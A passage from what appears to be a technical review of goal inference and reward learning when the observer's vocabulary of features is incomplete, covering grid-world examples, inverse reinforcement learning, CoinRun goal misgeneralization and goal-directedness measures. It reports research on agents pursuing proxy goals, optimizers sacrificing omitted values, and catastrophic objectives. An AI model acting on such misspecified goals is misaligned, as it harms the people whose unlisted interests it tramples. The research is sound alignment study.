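| 2 and 3 | −0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.75 |

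Every starting cell is equally likely, so each policy passes through the middle cell just as often, and just as early, as its mirror image. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the best policy in the table from the worst. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy, a learner who perfectly matches its visits to the middle cell may still collect −0.75 per step. The teaching risk is 1, because the only cell the learner can recognize has a reward of zero.

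A cautious teacher would do better to demonstrate the second policy. If we ignore policies that choose actions at random, only the third policy matches it, so the learner would lose at most 0.25 per step in the long run. A learner with inadequate features can take a greater risk by learning from the most skillful demonstration than from a less skillful one.

Learners usually do much better than the bound in Theorem 1 guarantees. In experiments on a 20 by 20 grid with 100 true features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random maps from these features to between 1 and 100 numbers. Performance varied less between learners as the teaching risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was fairly large. Learners also did better when future rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones, because they then only needed to find some rewarding cell, however distant.

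The random maps may make these results look more reassuring than they should. A random map typically mixes all 100 features, so every feature leaves some trace in the numbers the learner sees. If a person lists the features by hand and forgets one, that feature leaves no trace unless it happens to vary with the listed ones.

### When the approximation is good enough

The learners in these experiments used an algorithm from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every earlier policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the resulting policy will perform almost as well as the expert under the true reward, but not that the weights will be correct, since matching the expert's feature totals is enough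 to perform that well.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, but Abbeel and Ng also consider rewards that only approximate one. They write the true reward as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part of the reward in state s that the features don't capture. If e is the largest size of this error in any state, the algorithm's performance falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times e. They call this a "graceful degradation of performance".

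If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, an error of at most e per step adds up to at most e/(1 − γ) over a whole run. This error can occur for both the expert and the learner, so the uncaptured part of the reward can cause a loss of at most 2e/(1 − γ). When rewards are no larger than 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 in every state causes a loss of at most 2% of that maximum.

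This guarantee is strong when the features are slightly wrong everywhere but weak when they are badly wrong in a few places. Suppose a shaded cell is worth 1 and any other cell 0, and each quadrant of the grid has its own feature. The weighted sum must assign a single value to the whole top-right quadrant, where the corner is worth 1 and the other three cells are worth 0. The best compromise is 0.5, so e is 0.5 and the bound is 1/(1 − γ). No two policies can differ in value by more than that, so the guarantee rules nothing out, even though the closest set of quadrants has only one of the 16 cells wrong.

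A program with an incomplete list of features can still reproduce behavior well in familiar conditions. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a highway simulator, using 15 features that recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which included driving carefully and hitting as many cars as possible. The program imitated all five recognizably. In the careful style, the share of time it spent in each lane was within five percentage points of the human driver's.

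Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person driving may really be maximizing "personal happiness", which none of the 15 features measures. The imitation worked because lanes and distances described the relevant choices in this simulator. The same weights would not help a driver respond to an ambulance approaching from behind, for example, because no feature records one.

### Optimizing the inferred goal

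A goal that predicts behavior well can be a poor one to pursue. In the grid, "A" correctly predicts that an agent in the shade will be in the top half. But if a robot in row 3, column 4 is given the goal "reach A", its shortest route is one step up, into an unshaded cell, and it has no reason to go further. The original agent visited only the shaded part of the top half because it was pursuing the shade.

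An optimizer given a weighted sum may sacrifice whatever the sum leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is better for the person, that each attribute has a minimum, and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between attributes. The robot's objective is fixed and increases with every attribute it includes.

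Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

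| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and take few resources to raise. After the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain. In the simulation by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, true utility also rose and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

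The first theorem does not by itself imply disaster, because a minimum level of diversity might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete objective of this kind, however the robot optimizes.

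Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when an incomplete objective is safe to use. If the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, an objective that values the listed attributes correctly is safe, though protecting a long and unknown list of attributes is hard. Alternatively, the objective can list the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of resources. If the robot wastes no resources, any small improvement in this objective also improves true utility. In the table, these attributes are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. The person would then have to stop the robot or change its objective.

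A complete list of features does not remove the danger if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that increase with every attribute a person cares about but trade them off differently than the person does. In their example, a program runs a restaurant, and its objective increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. More generally, if the feasible outcomes are bounded, any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse is the optimum of some objective that increases in every attribute.

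A goal that is wrong about only a few states can also be harmful. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a program controls two railroad switches, which have four possible settings. Its values match those of the human operators for three settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An optimizer using these values will therefore choose the collision. The goal "A and B" also gets one cell wrong, but the error is harmless to a robot seeking shade because it leaves out a good cell rather than including a bad one. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist but acknowledge that this does not show how likely training is to produce one.

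The harm also depends on how capable the optimizer is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that most known cases of programs exploiting a flawed objective have been benign. They study worlds in which skillfully pursuing an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and does little damage, but a superintelligent one might rearrange the world to suit an objective unrelated to human preferences. They prove that, under their conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

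## When behavior is credited to the wrong predicate

Suppose the shade covers exactly the top-left quadrant. The goal "A and B" then has no wrong cells and fits everything the agent does. If an observer starts with equal probabilities for every set of quadrants and then sees the agent at ten random places in the shade, the size principle gives "A and B" a posterior probability of about 99.7%.

Then the sun moves, the shade shifts to the bottom-right quadrant, and the agent follows it. The agent's goal hasn't changed, but "A and B" only described where the shade had been. An observer who keeps updating will settle on the smallest expressible goal that covers both sets of sightings, "(A and B) or (not A and not B)". This goal also fails when the shade reaches the top-right quadrant.

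If the shade covers exactly the cells where A and B are both true, no sighting can contradict "A and B" until the shade moves. In the earlier case, where the shade covered one extra cell in the corner, a sighting in that cell would have contradicted it.

### How a listed feature absorbs a missing one

Statisticians know this error as *omitted-variable bias*, and a short calculation shows how large it is. Suppose the true reward is R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, but only f₁ is in the vocabulary. Write f₂ as its best straight-line prediction from f₁ plus a remainder:

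f₂ = c + δf₁ + u

Here c is a constant, u is the part of f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and δ is the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of f₁. If both features vary by the same amount, δ is simply their correlation. Substituting this into the reward gives:

R = w₂c + (w₁ + w₂δ)f₁ + w₂u

A regression of R on f₁ alone therefore gives f₁ a weight of w₁ + w₂δ, which is the listed feature's own weight plus δ times the missing feature's weight.

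Suppose a person moving a cup cares only about keeping it away from their body, but a program records only its distance from a laptop. The table lists four possible paths and the cup's distance from the person's body on each in two differently arranged rooms.

| Path | Distance from laptop (cm) | Distance from body, room 1 (cm) | Distance from body, room 2 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
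| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The true weights are 0 for the laptop and 1 for the body. In room 1 the two distances have a correlation of 0.8, so the regression gives the laptop a weight of 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the person slightly preferred to have the cup near the laptop, with a true weight of −0.5, the regression would give +0.3, which has the wrong sign. In room 2 the correlation is zero, so the regression gives the laptop its correct weight.

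The remainder, w₂u, is the only sign that something is missing. In room 1, laptop distance accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in reward, and the other 36% looks like noise. In the shaded quadrant there is no remainder, because "A and B" and "shaded" are true in the same cells, so δ is 1 and "A and B" gets all of the credit. After the shade moves to the bottom right, none of the top-left cells is shaded, while 4 of the other 12 are, so δ becomes −1/3. An observer who started over with only this predicate would conclude that the agent dislikes the top-left quadrant.

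This formula is only approximate for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from choices rather than observing them directly. A missing feature also makes the choices look more random, which shrinks the inferred weights.

### Avoiding a body or avoiding a laptop

The cup example comes from an experiment in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, passing a laptop. The vocabulary's three features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. The participants were told to keep the cup away from their bodies to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, but none of the features measured the cup's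 distance from the person.

In one arrangement, the program found no weights that explained the demonstrations well. The researchers then repeated the test with the participants starting from a different position, and the 12 demonstrations fell into two clusters:

- In one cluster, the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop. Given a demonstration from this cluster, the program concluded that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. It also reported high situational confidence, an estimate of how well any candidate goal explains the behavior.
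- In the other cluster, people took the shortest path that avoided their body, whether or not it came near the laptop. Given one of these demonstrations, the program spread its probability almost evenly over the candidates and reported low confidence.

When the program used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence stayed low, though the laptop goal came out slightly ahead.

Everyone in this test had the same instruction, and the program used the same three features throughout, so only the paths determined whether it credited the behavior to the laptop. A vocabulary that works well in one kitchen can therefore lead the program to a confident mistake in another.

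Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the laptop result as a limitation but consider the program's behavior reasonable, because it either finds another feature that serves the original task or reports that it cannot interpret the demonstration. Their view is fair as long as the furniture and the person stay where they are. If the person moves to the other side of the table, a robot avoiding the laptop might carry the coffee straight toward them.

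Corrections can cause the same error. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), people pushed a robot arm while it was moving, to show that they wanted something done differently. The standard learning rule compares the features of the corrected path with those of the original:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

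The weights are costs, and α is the step size. The rule treats every change in a listed feature as intended by the person. If someone pushes the arm away from their body and it also drops 5 cm toward the table, then with α = 0.1 the weight on height rises by 0.5. The robot then learns to stay near the table, which the person never asked for.

People also corrected a robot that held a cup at the wrong angle. When cup angle was missing from the vocabulary, their attempts to keep the cup upright changed the weight on distance from the table, and the arm began to move up and down erratically. The rule would produce this if some twists of the cup happened to lower the arm and others to raise it. Bobu and colleagues note that people tend to change more than one feature by accident when they push a robot. The layout of the room linked the missing feature to a listed one in the demonstrations, while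 in the corrections the link came from the difficulty of moving one part of a robot arm without moving the rest.

The researchers tested the consequences with 12 participants, who each performed four tasks. When the correction concerned a missing feature, a rule that updated less on pushes the listed features could not explain produced a final path closer to the intended one than the standard rule, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the correction concerned a listed feature, the two rules performed about equally well.

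### A habit stated as a requirement

A specification can contain a false requirement even when the vocabulary can express the true goal. In the table-setting experiment, for example, one spurious rule was that the fork be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues found that only four of the 71 demonstrations had broken it.

The order of fork and spoon probably had a cause, such as habit or which piece was closer to hand. But the likelihood has no term for habits, so the model can only treat a regularity in the demonstrations as part of the goal or as coincidence. The size principle favors treating it as part of the goal, and the prior that produced this rule also favors long sequences.

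The method can make this worse because it treats demonstrations as independent evidence. The six participants gave about 12 demonstrations each, so if one person always picks up the fork first, the program counts that habit about 12 times. Demonstrations from new participants would therefore test the rule better than more demonstrations from the same six people.

Shah and colleagues classify such rules as "extra" constraints, which restrict the task too much but do not lead to incorrect behavior. Putting the fork down first does no harm when a robot sets the table. But they also want to use inferred specifications to judge whether someone has done a task acceptably. Anyone judging by the fork rule would reject four correctly laid tables.

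### When the observer has a concept the agent lacks

In the cases so far, the person cared about something the observer could not describe. An observer can also go wrong by assuming that a person makes a distinction they do not. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes that everyone recognizes bike lanes might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

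They tested this idea with mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and several dark blue blocks, each three by three cells. Some blocks had light blue cells, called notches, that a person could walk through. Simulated demonstrators preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one, and either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid. Each of these four types of demonstrator walked through three mazes.

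In the hard case, the demonstrator preferred pink but did not know about the notches. They could see a way to the pink goal in only one of the three mazes, so they went to the yellow goal in the other two. Rane and colleagues compared two inference programs on this case. A reward-only program, which assumed that the demonstrator planned with the true map, inferred with high confidence that they preferred yellow. A joint program estimated both the demonstrator's preference and their understanding of the maze, and correctly identified the preference as pink.

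Suppose, for simplicity, that a demonstrator who sees a way to both goals goes to the preferred one 90% of the time, and a demonstrator who sees a way to only one goal always goes there. The observer sees one visit to pink, in the maze where pink is plainly reachable, and two visits to yellow.

| Preference | Knows about notches? | Probability of the three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
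| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |

The reward-only program uses just the top two rows, so it favors yellow by 9 to 1. If all four rows are equally probable beforehand, the joint program gives pink a probability of 0.909/1.09, or about 83%. It favors pink because the single visit to pink came from the only maze in which the demonstrator could see a way to both goals.

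The reward-only program failed because it had a more accurate map than the demonstrator, who mistook the notches for walls. An observer who made the same mistake would have seen that the demonstrator had no choice in two of the mazes. Adding predicates to an observer's vocabulary can therefore make an inference worse if the observer assumes that the agent uses them too.

Rane and colleagues also showed the same paths to 100 human participants and asked what each demonstrator preferred and whether they knew about the notches. In the hard case, 70% of participants correctly inferred a preference for pink. In the other three cases, at least 98% identified the preferred goal. Across the four cases, participants' judgments about preferences correlated more strongly with those of the joint program (0.970) than with those of the reward-only program (0.757).

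These correlations rest on only four data points each. The instructions had also warned participants that some people might not notice the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can take a missing concept into account when someone points it out, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves. The researchers also gave the joint program the one alternative understanding it needed. They acknowledge that such a simple list would not be enough in the real world, where a person might overlook countless features.

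They also give a general bound on the damage. If the observer ignores the demonstrator's mistaken picture of the world, the resulting gap in performance is at most

γ · Rmax · M / (1 − γ)²

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, Rmax is the largest reward in absolute terms, and M is the largest disagreement between the true effects of an action and those the demonstrator expects. M can be no larger than 2, and it reaches 2 when the demonstrator thinks a move is blocked but it always succeeds, as with a notch. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the bound is then 180. But no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 in such a world, so for the notches the bound rules nothing out. It gives a useful guarantee only when the demonstrator's picture of the world is nearly right.

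### CoinRun and how goals generalize

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to move right, but it might have been trying to reach the wall at the end instead.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. But the agent also contained a second network, which estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. "Move right" described the agent's behavior, while "reach the wall" better matched the second network's estimates. A vocabulary with a predicate for only one of these could not have expressed the difference.

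A count of collected coins could also have misled an observer into thinking that the agent wanted them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. Most of the coins the agent collected happened to be in its path. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

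More recent work examines which of several correlated features an agent learns to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in small mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted about 90% of an agent's clear preferences in pairs not used to fit the scores.

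Shape usually influenced these choices more than color. An agent trained to reach red crosses would tend to prefer a black cross to a red ring, so an observer whose vocabulary contained only colors would predict the wrong choice. In an earlier maze experiment, however, color had more influence. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

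Brown and Young also found that an agent's preferences depend on its whole training history. Agents that learned to reach one object and then another kept valuing features of the first object, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses has little need to learn about black when training starts rewarding black crosses. An observer who knew only the last stage of training could easily credit the agent's behavior to the wrong feature.

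To predict such effects, they fitted a table of similarities between features. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on one goal, their model gives:

value of new object / value of goal = similarity(new object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

This has the same form as δ, with similarity in place of covariance. The fitted table implies that training on a red cross gives a black cross about 69% of the red cross's value, and a red ring about 25%. The full model picked the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut cases. However, the study used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

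The model's own vocabulary is fixed at four colors and six shapes, and its table suggests that a predicate may be missing. Training on a solid diamond raises the value of a solid circle and lowers that of a ring, but barely changes that of a hollow diamond. The table also treats rings and hollow diamonds as similar. The agents may be responding to whether a shape is filled in, which the vocabulary doesn't include. The pattern is imperfect, though, because solid circles and hollow diamonds also come out as similar.

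Sometimes an agent learns a rule that few observers would think to list. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a human-readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid, and a patch of lava was always in the same place. The agent solved the task consistently, so an observer might have concluded that it was trying to reach the corner. The tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava.

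### When varied environments help

There is good evidence that these mistakes come from narrow data and that more varied environments would break the misleading correlations. A few randomly placed coins greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, and *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

But variation helps only if it separates the intended goal from the features that correlate with it. CoinRun already generated levels automatically, with different layouts, obstacles and enemies, but this didn't help while the coin stayed at the right-hand end, because the coin still correlated with the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". A small amount of the right variation is not always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese,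 they placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent continued to use location as a guide until that region was quite large.

In the formula, δ changes only if the missing feature varies separately from the listed one. An experimenter can sometimes arrange this without knowing what is missing. Moving the laptop to a random place before each demonstration would break its correlation with the person's body and with anything else in the room that people might be avoiding. But an experimenter can't move the top-left quadrant of a grid or the right-hand end of a level. They have to move the shade or the coin instead, and they may never do so if they haven't thought of it.

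Variation also helps a trained agent more than it helps an observer with an incomplete vocabulary. The CoinRun agent could see the coin on the screen, so a few levels with the coin elsewhere rewarded it for using the coin's position. An inference program whose only predicate was "at the right-hand end" could not infer from those levels that the coin was the goal. If 2% of the coins were in random places, δ would fall from 1 to roughly 0.98, and the program would still credit nearly all the behavior to the right-hand end.

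Once someone has listed both candidates, choosing between them may take very little information. Armstrong and colleagues let a program explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without telling it when it had earned a reward. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

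If the missing feature stays off the list, variation can remove the false credit without revealing the true goal. In room 2 of the cup example, laptop distance correctly gets a weight of zero, but the program has no other feature to explain why the person chose one path over another.

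## When the goal leaves no mark in the labels

Now the shade is in the four corner cells of the grid, one in each quadrant. Each morning the agent picks a cell for the day, always a shaded one, and it picks each of the four equally often. An observer who records only whether the cell is in A (the top two rows) and whether it is in B (the left two columns) sees each of the four possible labels on about a quarter of the mornings.

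An agent that picked any of the 16 cells at random would produce every label with the same probability, so the observer could never tell the two agents apart, however many mornings they watched. Once the agent has appeared in all four quadrants, the only set of quadrants that fits is the whole grid, and a Bayesian observer becomes certain that the agent has no preference. Someone who could see the shade would soon conclude that the agent prefers it, because a random agent would pick ten shaded cells in a row with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

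The agent's movements can still produce a pattern in the labels. If the shade instead covers the four middle cells, again one per quadrant, and the agent keeps moving from one to the next, its label changes at every step. This would rarely happen for long if the agent were wandering. The observer would notice the pattern but would probably conclude that the agent likes changing quadrants.

### Three ways for a goal to stay hidden

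A goal may distinguish only between states that share a label, as with the shaded corners. Similarly, a host might always take the chipped plate and give guests the good ones. If the labels record only whether there is a plate at each place, the trace is the same whoever gets the chipped one, so no formula over those labels can state the host's goal.

The feature the agent cares about may also never vary among the observed options. A shopper who insists on fair-trade coffee will show no sign of it in a shop that sells no other kind. When an observer infers weights from choices, only differences in reward between the options matter. If every option has the same value f for a feature with weight w, the term wf cancels out of every comparison, so the choices give no information about w, even if "fair-trade" is in the vocabulary.

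The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in a grid world shows something similar. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model collected the key in every run, as any competent agent would. Its attraction to keys became visible only when the researchers removed the door. The model then made 75% of its wrong moves toward the useless key. When it had two equally short paths, one with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

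Finally, the goal may matter only under conditions that have not yet occurred. For example, a rule from Shah and colleagues requires the dessert spoon to reach the table if the menu includes dessert. If no demonstration includes dessert, every demonstration satisfies this rule, even if the demonstrator never uses a spoon for dessert. Because of the size principle, ten demonstrations without dessert would still favor including the rule by 1,024 to 1, even though the rule never applied.

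A new predicate would reveal the host's preference about plates. The preferences about coffee and dessert spoons would stay hidden until the observer saw the shopper in a different shop or the host serving dessert.

### Label traces and raw actions

How much an observer can recover about a goal depends on what data the method uses. Shah and colleagues' program uses only the label trace, not the demonstrators' actions. Suppose the agent starts in row 3, column 3 and walks two steps to the shaded corner in row 4, column 4. Its label trace is "neither", "neither", "neither", the same as if it had stood still, so no analysis of the trace can recover the goal.

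Maximum-entropy methods also use the actions and a model of how the world responds to them. Such a method would have a record of two moves that no goal over A and B explains. If moving takes effort, those moves would look like a mistake.

Bobu and colleagues give a clear example with their coffee-carrying robot arm. They assume that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β is 0 for someone acting at random and grows as the person gets closer to perfect. The program infers β, which measures its situational confidence, together with the weights on its three features. The researchers gave it two demonstrations:

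- A person guided the arm imperfectly while trying to keep the cup close to the table, which is a listed feature. The program found the right weights and a moderately high β.
- A computer generated a perfect path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which is not a listed feature. The program spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

A flawless demonstration of an unlisted goal therefore looked less competent than a clumsy demonstration of a listed one. A low β can indicate that the goal is missing from the list, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a program may instead treat the effects of a missing goal as slight noise, especially if its candidate goals are rich enough to explain most behavior fairly well.

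In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, a demonstrator pursuing a goal could look worse than one acting at random. The agent had ten steps to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and if it got wet, it had to dry off before recharging. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. The researchers compared how well different goals explained all six, using the natural logarithm of each goal's likelihood relative to random actions.

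| Candidate goal | Log-likelihood relative to random actions |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Eventually recharge | 5 |
| Eventually recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

Suppose the vocabulary had contained only a predicate for lava. An observer choosing between "avoid lava" and "no goal" would have favored "no goal" by e²², or about 3.6 billion to 1, even though avoiding lava was part of the task. This is presumably because an agent that cared only about avoiding lava would have kept further away from it. The raw record still contains the evidence for the full task, so if someone later adds the missing predicates, the same six demonstrations will strongly favor the full task.

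Using the dynamics does not help if every candidate is blind to the goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, score a specification by how much more often the demonstrator satisfies it than random actions would. With n demonstrations, the logarithm of the evidence for a specification is approximately

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

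where p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the specification and q is the probability that random actions satisfy it. They also require p to be at least as large as q. In the grid with shaded corners, the agent satisfies "A and B" on a quarter of mornings, and so does a random agent. With p = q, both terms are zero. The same is true of every other set of quadrants. If "shaded" were a candidate, p would be 1 and q would be 1/4, so each morning would add ln 4 and multiply the odds by four.

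### Measuring goal-directedness

One might hope to detect that an agent has some goal without knowing which. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure for this. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, works as follows:

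1. Choose the decisions to explain and the *target variables*, which are the outcomes the system might care about.
2. Take a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and model agents that pursue it with every level of skill. For a single decision, an agent chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility.
3. Find the β that best predicts the actual behavior. The score is the average log-probability this model gives to the system's choices, minus the average under random choice.
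4. Repeat this for every utility function over the target variables and keep the highest score.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69.

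We can do the same calculation for the shade, again assuming that the agent picks one cell each morning and chooses each shaded cell equally often. The table gives the agent's score for three choices of target variable.

| Where the shade is | Labels A and B | Exact cell | Shaded or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left quadrant | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Top-left quadrant and top-right corner | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
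| The four corners | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One random cell per quadrant, new each morning | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

(The 0.89 is a limit, which the score approaches as the utility function makes the bottom half worse and worse.)

An agent whose goal depends only on an unlisted variable can therefore score exactly zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score "may be misleadingly low" if a system pursues a variable that nobody thinks to measure. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, and point out that a system may still be goal-directed when that evidence is lacking.

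More detailed variables do not always help. In the last row of the table, the agent visits every cell equally often over time, so even its exact position shows no preference. Detailed variables can also make a high score too easy to get. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the target variables are its own actions. Measuring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

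A listed goal also becomes harder to detect as it becomes easier to achieve. In a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal region from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have earned a high reward. If every square were equally good, the score would be zero, as it is for the coffee buyer in the fair-trade shop.

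In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how an observer could distinguish a goal described by n propositions from one that adds another proposition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on the observer's choices, including which variables to use. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

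The shade example supports the more modest claim that the score depends on the observer's list but the agent's response to shade does not. If someone moves the shade, the agent will follow it, whatever the observer records.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even an observer who knows the agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much past behavior reveals about an agent's choices in a new environment. They make four main assumptions:

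- The agent acts on a model of what causes what in the world.
- The model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.
- The agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility.
- The observer can see that utility, along with the agent's decisions and the circumstances.

The bounds apply to the *preference gap*, the difference in the agent's expected utility between two decisions. If the gap is positive under every world model that fits the data, the observer can rule out the worse decision.

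In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 2/5 of patients are at level 1. Of all patients, 2/5 are at level 1 and would do well with treatment 1, while 1/5 are at level 1 and would do well with treatment 0. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

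The data don't show how the other three-fifths of patients would respond at level 1. The AI might expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 2/5 to all of the patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 1/5 to 4/5. Its preference gap in favor of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data perfectly but lead to opposite choices, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

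In simple cases like this, the observer can rule out the worse treatment only if the better one's observed advantage is larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. Here the advantage is 1/5 and the unknown share is 3/5, so the observer can't rule it out. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact for changes of this kind, so no other analysis of the same data could do better under the same assumptions. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range.

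If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, past behavior rules out nothing. Partial knowledge helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons. For patients at level 1, the gap in favor of treatment 1 is then guaranteed to be at least −0.55, compared with −1 without any data.

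This limit differs from a missing predicate. In the medical example, the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve but not what it believes about unfamiliar conditions. An observer with a predicate for shade may know that the agent seeks shade but not where it will go on the first cloudy day. Adding predicates for the goal would not help, but watching the agent under clouds would. By contrast, in the shaded-corners example, an observer with only the predicates A and B can't state the goal even for conditions they have watched many times.

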